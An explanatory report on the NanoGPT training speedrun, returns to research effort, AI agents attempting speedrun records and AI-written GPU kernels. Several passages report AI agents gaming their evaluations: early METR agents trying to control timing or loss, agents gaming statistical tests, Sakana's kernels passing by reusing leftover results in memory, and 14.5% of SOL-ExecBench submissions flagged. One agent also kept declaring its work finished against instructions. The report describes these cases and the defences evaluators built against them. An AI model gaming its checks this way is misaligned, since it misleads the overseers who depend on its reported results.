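The effort per halving rose about twelvefold, while the time per halving rose less than sevenfold. Effort rose faster because contestants worked more hours each month. By METR's figures, they put in roughly 330 hours in the first eight months, or a little over 40 a month, and nearly 90 a month after that.

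METR found no further rise in the effort needed for each 1% gain after record 19. A 1% gain took about as much work when the record was 3 minutes as when it was 1.5 minutes. Efficiency doubled over this range, so the effort per 1% gain should have risen by a factor of 2^β. If it didn't rise, β is close to 0.

Including the early period gives a very different answer. Training became 14 times as fast over the first 330 hours and 33 times as fast over the full 1,650. A single β that fits both figures is about 1.9, which makes r about 0.5. But the first 330 hours leave out the years of outside research that contestants drew on. Counting that research would increase the effort attributed to the early gains and make β smaller.

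### How far to trust the steady cost

The later estimate also has problems, because the judge's figures agreed poorly with what contributors remembered. For record 46, the judge estimated about 7 hours because the final code change was small, but the contributor reported 40 hours.

The correction factor does not fix this, because it scales every estimate by the same amount. That changes the total hours but not the trend, and β depends on the trend. The six records used for the correction all fall between numbers 34 and 58, so METR had no data to check whether the judge missed more of the work on the most recent records than on earlier ones. The factor is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.62, which puts the total between about 1,100 and 2,700 hours.

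METR checked whether the judge's estimates simply followed a record's place in the list. They were unrelated to the order of the records, although the judge had been told that later code is more complex and takes longer to change. The estimates varied a good deal from one record to the next, but they were also unrelated to the size of the gain. The steady effort per speed-up therefore comes from two flat averages, the percentage gained per record, which is well documented, and the judge's hours per record, which are not.

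Much of the work appears in neither source. One contributor estimated that he had spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, and METR did not assign those hours to any record. People who tried for a record and gave up are not on the list. Ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the speed-up, which METR takes as some evidence that there is no large group of unseen contributors, but the 38 include only people who succeeded.

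These effort estimates also leave out outside research. The judge estimated that a 1% gain took about two hours when the idea was imported and about eight times as long when it was invented. METR considers the later contributions mostly original, yet it classified two thirds of them as imported or adapted. If published ideas ran out, the effort needed for each gain could jump a second time.

METR says the stability surprised it and doubts it would hold over a wider range. The range is narrow for estimating β. If β were 0.5, the effort needed for a 1% gain would have risen by only 41% between 3 and 1.5 minutes, and the error in such rough estimates could easily hide that rise. With the same β, a 1% gain would take about 32 times as much effort after a thousandfold gain in efficiency.

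Contestants can also get the impression that savings are shrinking even when the percentage gains stay the same, because the same percentage of a shorter run is fewer seconds. A 1% gain saved 1.8 seconds in January 2025 and 0.8 seconds in June 2026.

### The power law of video-game records

The speedrun takes its name from contests to finish a video game as fast as possible, and these have much longer histories. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,731 records in 25 such contests. If T(n) is the time of the nth record, the typical gain from one record to the next follows a power law:

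ln(T(n)/T(n+1)) = a × n^b

On average, b is −0.93. With the fitted values, the first improvement on a record typically saves about 8%, the tenth 1% and the 49th 0.2%.

If b is below −1, the savings shrink so fast that their total is limited, and the record approaches a floor above zero. If b is −1 or higher, the formula has no floor, because sums such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grow without bound. The 95% interval for the average b runs from −1.01 to −0.86, so Erdil and Sevilla could not tell whether the typical contest was approaching a floor.

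They applied a similar formula to error rates on machine-learning benchmarks and found a b of about −0.5. Gains there shrank much more slowly, with no sign of a floor. These benchmarks measure accuracy rather than training time, and none of them had more than 13 improvements.

The NanoGPT records don't follow the video-game pattern closely. The first 20 records cut the time by an average of 13% each, and the next 58 by 1.3% each. This drop resembles a power law, though it is steeper. But with a b of −0.93, the typical gain should have fallen by another two thirds or more between records 20 and 78, and METR found no such fall. The difference might arise because NanoGPT contestants can replace almost any part of the program and draw on new research, while video-game speedrunners work on a game that stays the same.

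Record lists are also poor data for estimating β. Erdil and Sevilla found that a Jones-type equation fitted the video-game records badly. They also saw a few contests in which slow progress suddenly became fast. In their model, a gain ten times as large as recent ones still occurs about once in 50 records, so a run of small gains in the speedrun does not mean that no large ones remain.

### Estimates of r for other software

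Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software and, for comparison, for the American economy:

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program Stockfish | 0.83 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
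| American economy | 0.25 | – |

Stockfish has the best data and is the closest parallel to the speedrun. Volunteers propose small changes to the free chess program, and a shared system tests them. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests per day, and efficiency by how much less computing time a new version needs to play as well as an old one. The standard error of their estimate of r is 0.15, so r could still be slightly above 1. They estimate λ at 0.39, so doubling the number of tests raises the pace of progress by only 31%.

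The chess data also show that a quick calculation can mislead. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the careful estimate. This shortcut works only when effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates for long enough.

The other software estimates are far weaker. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of progress over several years, and they used the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for effort. The results depend heavily on which papers count and on the starting assumptions. Only the SAT solver estimate has an interval entirely above 1. Epoch AI gives these estimates less weight than the chess one, and adds that the computer-vision and reinforcement-learning figures measure how efficiently programs learn. The loop depends instead on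 how much compute it takes to run AI researchers.

For language models, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022 and its staff 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field improved about threefold. If compute is given a weight of two thirds, these figures imply an r of roughly 0.95, before any reduction for a fixed supply of chips. Using Gundlach's estimate of 1.6-fold a year for efficiency instead of threefold gives an r of 0.4. His estimate may be too low for this purpose because it covers small models and leaves out better data. But r depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, which researchers still dispute.

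The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether r is above 1 for AI research. The speedrun supports only the conclusion that contestants used up the easy savings within eight months, then doubled training speed without a detectable rise in the effort needed for each further 1%. A software intelligence explosion would need gains of a thousandfold or more, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that returns get worse as software nears its limits, even if progress accelerates at first.

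## Whether AI agents can set speedrun records

On the main track, people now spend roughly 16 hours of work on each further 1% speedup. The loop argument depends on AI agents taking over that work. Several groups have tested how much progress agents can make, but they used different models, budgets and rules, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

### Repeating human progress

The easiest version of the task is to reproduce an existing record. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) contains 19 such tasks, drawn from the contest's history. The agent gets the code of one record and has to make it as fast as the next. It may also get a hint, ranging from pseudocode to a description in the style of a research paper. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers. If people had cut the time from 12 minutes to 11, an agent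 that reached 11.5 minutes would score 50%.

Over the 6,840 runs of *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, the best agents recovered less than half of the speedup that the human records achieved. With a detailed hint, the task is mostly programming, so these agents often failed to make an idea work even after it was explained to them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

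In May 2026, Intology, which develops an AI research system called Locus, published a more open-ended test called *NanoGPT-Bench*. Agents start from an old record and look for improvements themselves, with about 2.7 days, one machine with eight H100s and no internet access. Intology tested the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, and Karpathy's autoresearch. The agents recovered 9.3% of the progress that people had made in five months. They spent most of their compute tuning numerical settings. Claude Code and autoresearch considered changes to the algorithms more often than Codex did, but rarely implemented them.

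The 9.3% is a better result than it sounds. If people had progressed at an even pace over the five months, they would have taken about two weeks to get that far. METR estimates that contestants together worked nearly 90 hours a month, so those two weeks represent about 40 hours of work. The agents made the same progress in less than three days, though METR's longer runs suggest that they could not keep up that pace for five months.

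### AI systems on the list of records

By April 2026, the official history credited four records to an AI system and a human co-contributor. METR lists them:

| Record | AI system | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Better division of work among the chips, adjustable skip connections |
| 60 | Locus | Softcap and loss calculation in one kernel |
| 69 | Aster | Faster memory access in kernels |
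| 72 | Station | Higher minimum learning rate, shorter texts early in training |

Small teams built all four systems specifically for machine-learning research. METR rates the changes as shallow to moderate, and none of the main ideas originated in the speedrun. But most of the recent human records are no deeper, so four cases can't show that AI systems have shallower ideas than people. The list leaves out how many attempts failed, how much compute they used and how closely the human partner directed the work.

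Station also found a bug that people had missed for months. The compiled program silently ignored a setting called window_size. Finding this required checking whether the setting worked, but no new idea about training.

In June 2026 Recursive reported a larger gain, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Its system runs many lines of research in parallel, combines the promising ones and screens the results for luck and for tricks that exploit the scoring. At METR's rate, this 2.8% gain would take about 44 hours of human work. Wang links to the contest's code repository in a post about the result, but the link doesn't show that the maintainers accepted the time as a record.

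### Unattended search on nanochat

Agents have also worked on nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a small chatbot. In March 2026 he released autoresearch, which lets a coding agent search for changes to nanochat's training code that produce a better model in exactly five minutes of training on one GPU. The agent edits the code, trains a model and keeps the edit if the model has improved.

The measure of quality is bits per byte, which is the total loss on held-out text, converted from natural to base-2 logarithms and divided by the number of bytes in the text. Because the loss is divided by bytes instead of tokens, a new vocabulary does not change what the score means, as it can in the speedrun.

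Karpathy let an AI agent run about 700 experiments and kept about 20 of its changes. Together, the changes cut nanochat's "time to GPT-2" from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The project's *Leaderboard* defines this as the time eight H100s need to train a model that beats the largest GPT-2 on CORE, a score based on 22 tests. gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* reports that the agent found the changes on a 12-layer model and that they still helped on a 24-layer one.

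The 11% saving surprised Karpathy, who thought he had already tuned nanochat well by hand. Contestants on the main track would need more than 170 hours to achieve the same saving. But nanochat, unlike the main track, had not been through two years of competition, and other changes had already cut its time from 3.04 hours in January.

Dozens of people with hundreds of agents have since pooled their results in a project called autoresearch@home. Recursive removed some minor scoring tricks from the project's best solution, ran it with ten random seeds and measured 0.9372 bits per byte. Recursive's own system found a solution that scores 0.9109 and reaches the quality of Karpathy's first overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as the project's best.

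Recursive then gave its system a much worse starting point, a plain Transformer trained with AdamW. The system improved the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, again slightly better than the community's score. Recursive concedes that the system may not have discovered these improvements independently, because the underlying models' training data may include many of the published techniques, including the community's.

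### The optimizer track with human entries at hand

For two weeks in spring 2026, Prime Intellect let two agents, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, work on the optimizer track using otherwise idle chips. They did about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 H200 chip-hours, which would have taken a single eight-chip machine 73 days. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

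The agents could read the entries that people had submitted, and they depended on them heavily. Prime Intellect changed the instructions several times along the way:

| Phase | Opus 4.7 (steps) | GPT-5.5 (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate search | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| After the agents exchanged notes | – | 3,205 |
| Only ideas that pass a novelty check | No gain | No gain |
| Continuation with all earlier notes | 3,040 | 3,037 |
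| Continuation after people had overtaken both agents | 2,930 | 2,950 |

Neither agent improved on the baseline when every idea had to be new. They did better at combining and tuning published methods, but neither reliably checked for new human entries once it was running. When Opus 4.7 stopped working, Prime Intellect had to restart it. The restart led it to download the latest entries, which included Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that became part of its best recipe.

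People stepped in about 100 times, mostly to ask what an agent was doing. They also enforced the rules, restarted agents, and redirected those that had spent too long on one method. In the first run, Opus 4.7 was idle for about 22 hours because it kept declaring its work finished despite instructions to continue. GPT-5.5 rarely stopped, but it could spend hours on the same few settings.

Both agents also made mistakes in designing experiments. They did not always retune the learning rate before judging a new optimizer, so a good optimizer could look bad. Prime Intellect suspects they dropped SOAP, a relative of Muon, too early for this reason. Both final recipes use SOAP for some of the weights. GPT-5.5 also ended some runs before the learning rate had come down, so their losses are hard to compare with those of finished runs.

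The agents rarely removed components. They spent about 5% of the runs on pruning rounds, taking out one component at a time. One thorough round saved Opus 4.7 about 20 steps, a third of its eventual lead over the human entry.

### Eighteen models without the internet

Prime Intellect repeated the experiment on a larger scale in August 2026, this time without internet access. Its paper, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covers 153 runs by 18 models, each on a machine with eight H200s. The agents started from a tuned version of Muon that took 3,290 steps. They knew that a better method existed but not what it was. The best human entry, which the organizers had not yet accepted, took 2,600 steps.

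To claim an improvement, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times, with random seeds it could not change, and get an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe whose true average was 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the best result for each model. These are eight of them:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result (steps) | Agent's total working time (days) | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
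|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 2.7 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 1.6 | 7% |

The ranking is rough. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, more than the 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so strong models also got more time. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 stay ahead when every model gets the same number of hours, experiments or output tokens. The gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7 after one day was 230 steps, far more than chance would explain.

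GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments, reaching 2,950 steps in May, when it could read human entries, and 3,234 in August, when it could not. It had much less time in August and had to pass a somewhat stricter test. Still, the gap of nearly 300 steps suggests that much of its success in May came from ideas in the human entries.

Fable 5's result is the best evidence so far that an agent can make long-running progress by itself. Without seeing any entries, it needed well under the 2,990 steps that people had reached in May. Its recipe takes 17% fewer steps than the starting one, but the track doesn't time runs, so the recipe may not take 17% less time. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. All the ingredients that worked resemble published ones, which the models may have learned in training.

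### What separated strong from weak models

Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas. According to Prime Intellect, the strong ones did better because they tested the ideas more carefully.

A failed experiment shows only that a change did not help one recipe, perhaps with one unlucky seed. The weaker models often dropped a whole family of ideas after a single run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful way of scaling the rows of a matrix because of its own bugs. The weaker models also discarded small gains that would have added up to a record.

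Stronger models tested borderline changes with three seeds and used eight only when a record seemed likely. They retested old ideas whenever the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a new best by revisiting a setting it had already tuned. Kimi K3 removed two components that had produced its previous best, after a new form of normalization made them useless. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made the recipe worse individually but better together. One of its late retests saved 31 steps.

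The instructions gave a slightly high estimate of the random variation between training runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured this variation itself, and these runs are concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42, the agent also found that the loss varies a little even with the same seed, because GPUs don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that compares two recipes on the same seed can detect smaller differences with the same compute.

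Some agents saved GPU time by testing an idea on a toy problem first. Kimi K3 had a version of SOAP that ended at a loss of 4.79, compared with 3.31 for Muon. The agent reproduced the failure on a small artificial problem and found that the updates were nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so they barely reduced the loss. The repaired version reached 3.57, which was still much worse than Muon, and Kimi K3 rejected SOAP because of that result rather than the original failure.

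In another case the toy problem was misleading. Muon's coefficients leave the singular values spread between about 0.68 and 1.13. Kimi K3 found coefficients that bring them within 0.1% of 1 in exact arithmetic, but a training run with these coefficients ended with a loss 0.002 higher. The agent accepted the result and changed its hypothesis.

### The expenditure horizon

A 1% gain found by an agent is an accomplishment only if people could not have found it for less money. METR therefore compares agents and people by cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same gain. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

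If g(x) is an agent's percentage gain in speed after spending x dollars, and people pay $2,500 for each 1%, the horizon is the point where

g(x) = x / 2,500

Suppose an agent finds a 1% gain for $500 and then nothing more. People would gain only 0.2% for $500 and would need $2,500 to match the agent, so the agent's horizon is $2,500. A sensible manager would stop the agent at $500 and hire people after that, which saves $2,000 compared with having people do everything.

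METR tested six models on the main track, starting from record 78 at 85.56 seconds. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including GPUs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did not make training faster, so their horizon is zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, while people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

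These horizons depend heavily on METR's estimate of what people cost, which is uncertain:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The value of the agents' gains is less certain than the gains themselves. At $1,000 the agents are hardly worth using, but at $10,000 they are more cost-effective than people for almost any budget METR gave them.

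METR's agents also used their machines wastefully. They always had 32 GPUs available, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A cheaper setup would hardly change the horizon, though, because the agents' progress levels off. In the example above, an agent that found its 1% for $250 instead of $500 would still have a horizon of $2,500.

Even when an agent beats people on a small budget, ten such runs do not beat people on a large one. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks them quickly, and a second agent of the same kind finds nothing left within reach. Some of the easy improvements had already been taken, since record 78 included the work of at least one AI system. If METR's explanation is right, each new generation of models brings a batch of savings rather than a steady supply, and the loop would need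 new generations to keep coming. Fable 5 fits this explanation less well than the models METR tested, because it saved another 284 steps after its first day on the optimizer track.

### Luck, memory and brittle tricks

Agents run so many experiments that luck alone can look like progress. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code in METR's test. If none of those versions had any real effect and an agent ran each one once, the luckiest run would typically have a final loss 3.1 standard deviations below average. The standard deviation among the Yale students' runs was about 0.0014, so that run's loss would be 0.0043 below average. In the students' data, 30 fewer steps raised the loss by 0.0038, so this luck would seem to save 34 steps, or 2.4% of the run. That is more than either of METR's best agents really gained.

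Averaging eight runs per version divides the standard deviation by √8 and reduces the illusory gain to about 0.8%. METR told its agents to confirm promising versions this way, and later ran each apparent advance at least 40 more times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 then disappeared. The estimated gains from Opus 4.8's individual changes add up to about 2%, but its final program was only 1.5% faster.

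Agents can also remember solutions from their training. METR originally started some runs from record 12, which dates from November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named value embeddings, which people had introduced in record 14. GPT-5.5 cited no source, but several of its changes closely resembled those in later records. METR discarded these runs as evidence. None of the models showed any knowledge of records after number 78 when asked about them. Starting from a recent record therefore reduces the problem, but models can still draw on what they have learned from research papers.

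In early versions of METR's test, agents tried to cheat. METR responded by preventing them from controlling the timing or the loss calculation, and by checking that the model is untrained when timing starts. Prime Intellect had seen agents game the statistical test in earlier experiments. In August it had another AI model inspect every run hourly, and ended the inspections after hundreds of reports with no case of cheating.

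Other changes obey the rules but are useless outside the contest. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the agents' changes he would accept. These are the largest:

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 60 fewer steps, a larger share of them on long texts | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good |
| Opus 4.8 | Narrower short attention window in the last phase | 0.6% | Accept, but less general |
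| Opus 4.8 | Train past the end of the schedule until the loss hits the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Average the output head's weights over recent steps | 0.5% | Accept, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating the feed-forward weights just before the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of training text | 0.4% | Accept, good |

The two rejected changes depend on the exact target of 3.28. Someone training a different model usually has no such target, and even in the speedrun, a small change elsewhere could stop these changes from working. The maintainer thought that freezing weights late in training was a reasonable technique, but that the agent had fitted it too closely to the speedrun.

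He would accept about 70% of the ideas, which account for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. That leaves real savings of about 0.8 seconds for Opus 4.8 and 0.4 seconds for GPT-5.5, close to the 0.6 seconds that the three Yale students found. His favorite was the faster data loading, which GPT-5.5 found by examining the times of individual steps in its logs. He called most of the rest "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they were less helpful for other models than what people contribute. METR adds that people also now find it harder to come up with large improvements.

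METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on progress in the speedrun, but it did not measure what people achieve with agents' help. People working with agents should do better than either alone if they use agents only where they help, but METR cites an earlier experiment in which people did worse with AI than without it. An experiment comparing contestants with and without agents would show whether agents help them, though METR expects it to be hard to organize.

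## GPU kernels and training code written by AI

An agent can test a new GPU kernel much more easily than a change to the speedrun's optimizer. To rule out luck, an optimizer change has to be tested by training the model about eight times, which takes over ten minutes on eight GPUs. A kernel only has to produce the same numbers as a slower program that people already trust, so a computer can run both on random inputs, compare the results and time the kernel. If the kernel takes a millisecond, 128 timed runs take about an eighth of a second. Even with compilation, a test often takes only seconds and usually needs only one GPU.

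Kernels therefore suit automated search very well. Better kernels shorten experiments, but an agent can find them without waiting for an experiment to finish, so the serial bottleneck largely does not limit this work.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system from Google DeepMind in which language models write code and an ordinary program scores it. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

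1. It picks an earlier program from its database, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes an edit, usually by quoting the lines to replace and writing new ones.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the evaluator.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

AlphaEvolve selects programs for variety as well as speed. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system returns only correct, high-scoring programs to its database and balances their scores against differences in properties such as length and complexity. Without this balance, the search could fill up with variants of a single idea.

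The 2025 version used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to produce many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, for occasional better suggestions. It needed thousands of attempts, while its predecessor FunSearch needed millions, so each test could take much longer, up to about 100 hours of computing. To save time, the evaluator can start with easy tests and drop any program that fails them.

Novikov and colleagues also tried a version without the database, which gave the language model the same initial program every time. This version did worse on both mathematical problems used for the comparison, so building on earlier attempts helps.

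### A faster kernel for Gemini

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train its Gemini models. Chips multiply large matrices in rectangular pieces called tiles, which must fit in a small, fast memory. Suppose a chip multiplies two n × n matrices using square tiles of width t. The result has (n/t)² tiles, and for each one the chip reads t rows of one matrix and t columns of the other from main memory, or 2tn numbers. In total it reads 2n³/t numbers, so doubling the tile width halves the amount of data it reads.

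But large tiles waste work on some matrices. A matrix with 1,100 rows needs five tiles of 256 rows, which cover 1,280 rows, so 14% of the work is padding. Nine tiles of 128 rows cover 1,152 rows and waste less than 5%. The best size also depends on the chip and on what else the kernel does.

Engineers can search for the best tile size by trial, but they have to repeat the search whenever the matrices change shape. They can also write a rule that picks a size for any shape, but this takes a lot of expertise. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule. Google collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, had AlphaEvolve tune the rule on half of them, and used the other half to check that it worked on new shapes. The rule changes only how the chip divides up the work, so the kernel still does the same calculation.

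The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Amdahl's law gives the kernel's share of the run. If the kernel's running time fell by 23%, the share p follows from:

0.23 × p = 0.01, so p = 4.3%

If the kernel instead did 23% more work per second, its running time fell by only 1 − 1/1.23 = 18.7%, and p is 5.3%. In an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Novikov applies the 23% to the running time, which supports the lower value of p. Both published numbers are rounded, so the calculation can only put the share at about 5%.

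By the lower estimate, the kernel took up a little over 3% of the run after the improvement, so further speedups to it could save at most that much. On a 90-day run, the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved is about 22 hours. Halving the run would take 69 such improvements, each cutting 1% of the remaining time.

The project may have saved more time for the engineers than for the training run. Novikov and colleagues write that days of automated experiments replaced several months of expert work, though Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the expert work as weeks. Engineers have to redo this kind of work for new chips, so automating it helps a laboratory keep its chips well utilized as its hardware changes.

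AlphaEvolve also improved the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The improvement recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which lets Google run more jobs at once but doesn't shorten any one experiment. In another test, AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster by editing code that a compiler had already optimized. That kernel belonged to a model already in use, so the speedup reduced the cost of running the model but did not shorten training.

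AlphaEvolve improved the training of the models it runs on, as the loop argument requires. But Novikov and colleagues call the gains for AlphaEvolve's infrastructure and language models "moderate" and say that each round of feedback takes months, so a saving of 1% per round adds up very slowly.

### What Google has reported since

By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool at Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system helps design the next generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips. In two days it also found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small store of frequently used data, which is the kind of work that had previously taken people months.

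The payments company Klarna reports that it doubled the speed of one of its largest training programs, a much larger gain than Google reported for Gemini, and that the model also got better. Klarna's engineers say AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, or one every five minutes on average (quoted in Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, reports a roughly fourfold speedup in training models that simulate molecules.

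These are customers' claims published by a company that sells the product, and they omit the failures. Neither update gives a new figure for Gemini's training time. Still, Klarna's code plausibly had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which specialists had worked on for years.

### KernelBench and the Sakana episode

Researchers can compare systems better if all of them work on the same kernels. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 tasks, each consisting of a PyTorch program to replace with a faster one. Their measure is the share of kernels that are both correct and more than p times as fast as the original:

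fast_p = (number of correct kernels with a speedup above p) / (number of tasks)

If a model writes correct kernels for 50 of the 250 tasks and 30 of them are faster than PyTorch's, its fast_1 score is 12%. fast_2 counts only the correct kernels that are more than twice as fast as PyTorch's. Ouyang and colleagues found that, at first, even the best models matched PyTorch in fewer than 20% of cases.

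Also in February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed that its AI system had written kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, but the largest gains were not real. Lange's paper *The AI CUDA Engineer* describes the system, which writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for GPUs. Other programmers soon discovered the problem by rerunning some of the kernels. The system had found flaws in the test that let kernels pass without doing all the work. Sakana AI acknowledged this and revised its claims.

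A test can leave the right answer in memory, where the kernel being tested can return it as its own output. Suppose the test runs the trusted program first, frees the memory that holds the result, and then runs the new kernel. If the kernel allocates memory for its output but writes nothing to it, it may get the same block back, with the right answer still there. The comparison then succeeds, and the kernel looks extremely fast because it has calculated nothing.

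Automated search makes such flaws more dangerous. A system that tries thousands of programs and keeps the fastest will favor any program that skips required computation, whether or not the shortcut was deliberate. AlphaEvolve avoided this risk with the Gemini kernel because it could change only the tile sizes.

Some of KernelBench's tasks were also poor tests of speed or correctness, and METR removed 43 tasks when it re-evaluated the benchmark in 2025. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* notes these removals and enlarges the inputs of many tasks. One task, which only replaces negative numbers with zero, had taken 0.013 milliseconds, so short that the fixed delay of starting a kernel can add as much to the measured time as the kernel itself. With larger inputs, it takes about 7 milliseconds.

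Other evaluators compared the results more strictly. *The FM Agent* (2025) reduced the permitted error from 0.01 to 0.0001. Under the 0.01 limit, a kernel that returned only zeros could pass any task whose correct results were all within 0.01 of zero.

The chipmaker Nvidia built its benchmark with cheating in mind. When Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, let an agent optimize their kernels, their checks flagged 14.5% of its submissions for gaming the test. Some of the agent's tricks exploited vague task descriptions, so they also removed tasks that allowed this. The table lists changes that evaluators have made:

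| Weakness | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Loose comparison of results | Permitted error cut to 0.0001 | *The FM Agent* |
| Slow first runs and noisy timing | 32 warm-up runs instead of 1, and 128 timed runs instead of 10 | *The FM Agent* |
| Tasks too short to time well | Larger inputs | Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab |
| Chip speed that varies during the test | Fixed clock speed | Lin and colleagues |
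| Data left in the cache by an earlier run | Cache cleared | Lin and colleagues |
| Kernels that interfere with the test program | Separate process for each kernel | Lin and colleagues |
| Known tricks in the submitted code | Automatic inspection of the code | Lin and colleagues |

An independent project, also called *KernelBench*, publishes a full record of each agent's work. Its organizer has disqualified several impressive results after an audit. He also counts how much text the agent produced while developing each kernel, because a 15-fold speedup is worth less if it takes eight times as much AI work.

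### How close kernels come to the hardware limit

A tenfold speedup over PyTorch can come from an excellent kernel or from a very slow starting program. SOL-ExecBench therefore measures how close a kernel gets to the shortest time that the hardware allows, which engineers call the speed of light:

shortest time = the larger of (FLOPs / peak rate) and (bytes moved / memory speed)

The speedrun's fused softcap kernel takes 2 milliseconds, the minimum for a kernel that reads and writes every logit once. Contestants could save more time only by merging it with the loss calculation.

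*SOLAR* (2026) calculates how far plain PyTorch, without its compiler, is from this limit on KernelBench. The figures are geometric means:

| Level | Tasks | Plain PyTorch time as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 100 | 4.3 |
| Short sequences of operations | 100 | 21.6 |
| Complete models | 50 | 54.6 |
| Newer, more ambitious tasks | 20 | 10.2 |

On a typical complete model, a program ten times as fast as plain PyTorch would still take more than five times as long as one running at the limit. The limit may be impossible to reach, since it assumes the software merges operations perfectly.

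SOL-ExecBench has 235 tasks, taken from 124 AI models and run on Nvidia's B200 chips. A kernel scores 0.5 if it is as fast as the benchmark's own starting version and 1 if it reaches the limit. Lin and colleagues' agent scored a median of 0.732.

In June 2026 Recursive reported that its research system had raised the best average score from 0.699 to 0.754, closing 18% of the gap to 1. This shows that an AI system could still improve kernels that had already been optimized for this benchmark. The score is not a speed, so the result does not mean that the kernels became 18% faster.

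When language models write GPU kernels, they are best at reducing memory access. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) finds that they can beat uncompiled PyTorch by merging operations that spend most of their time waiting for memory. They rarely beat compiled PyTorch when arithmetic takes most of the time.

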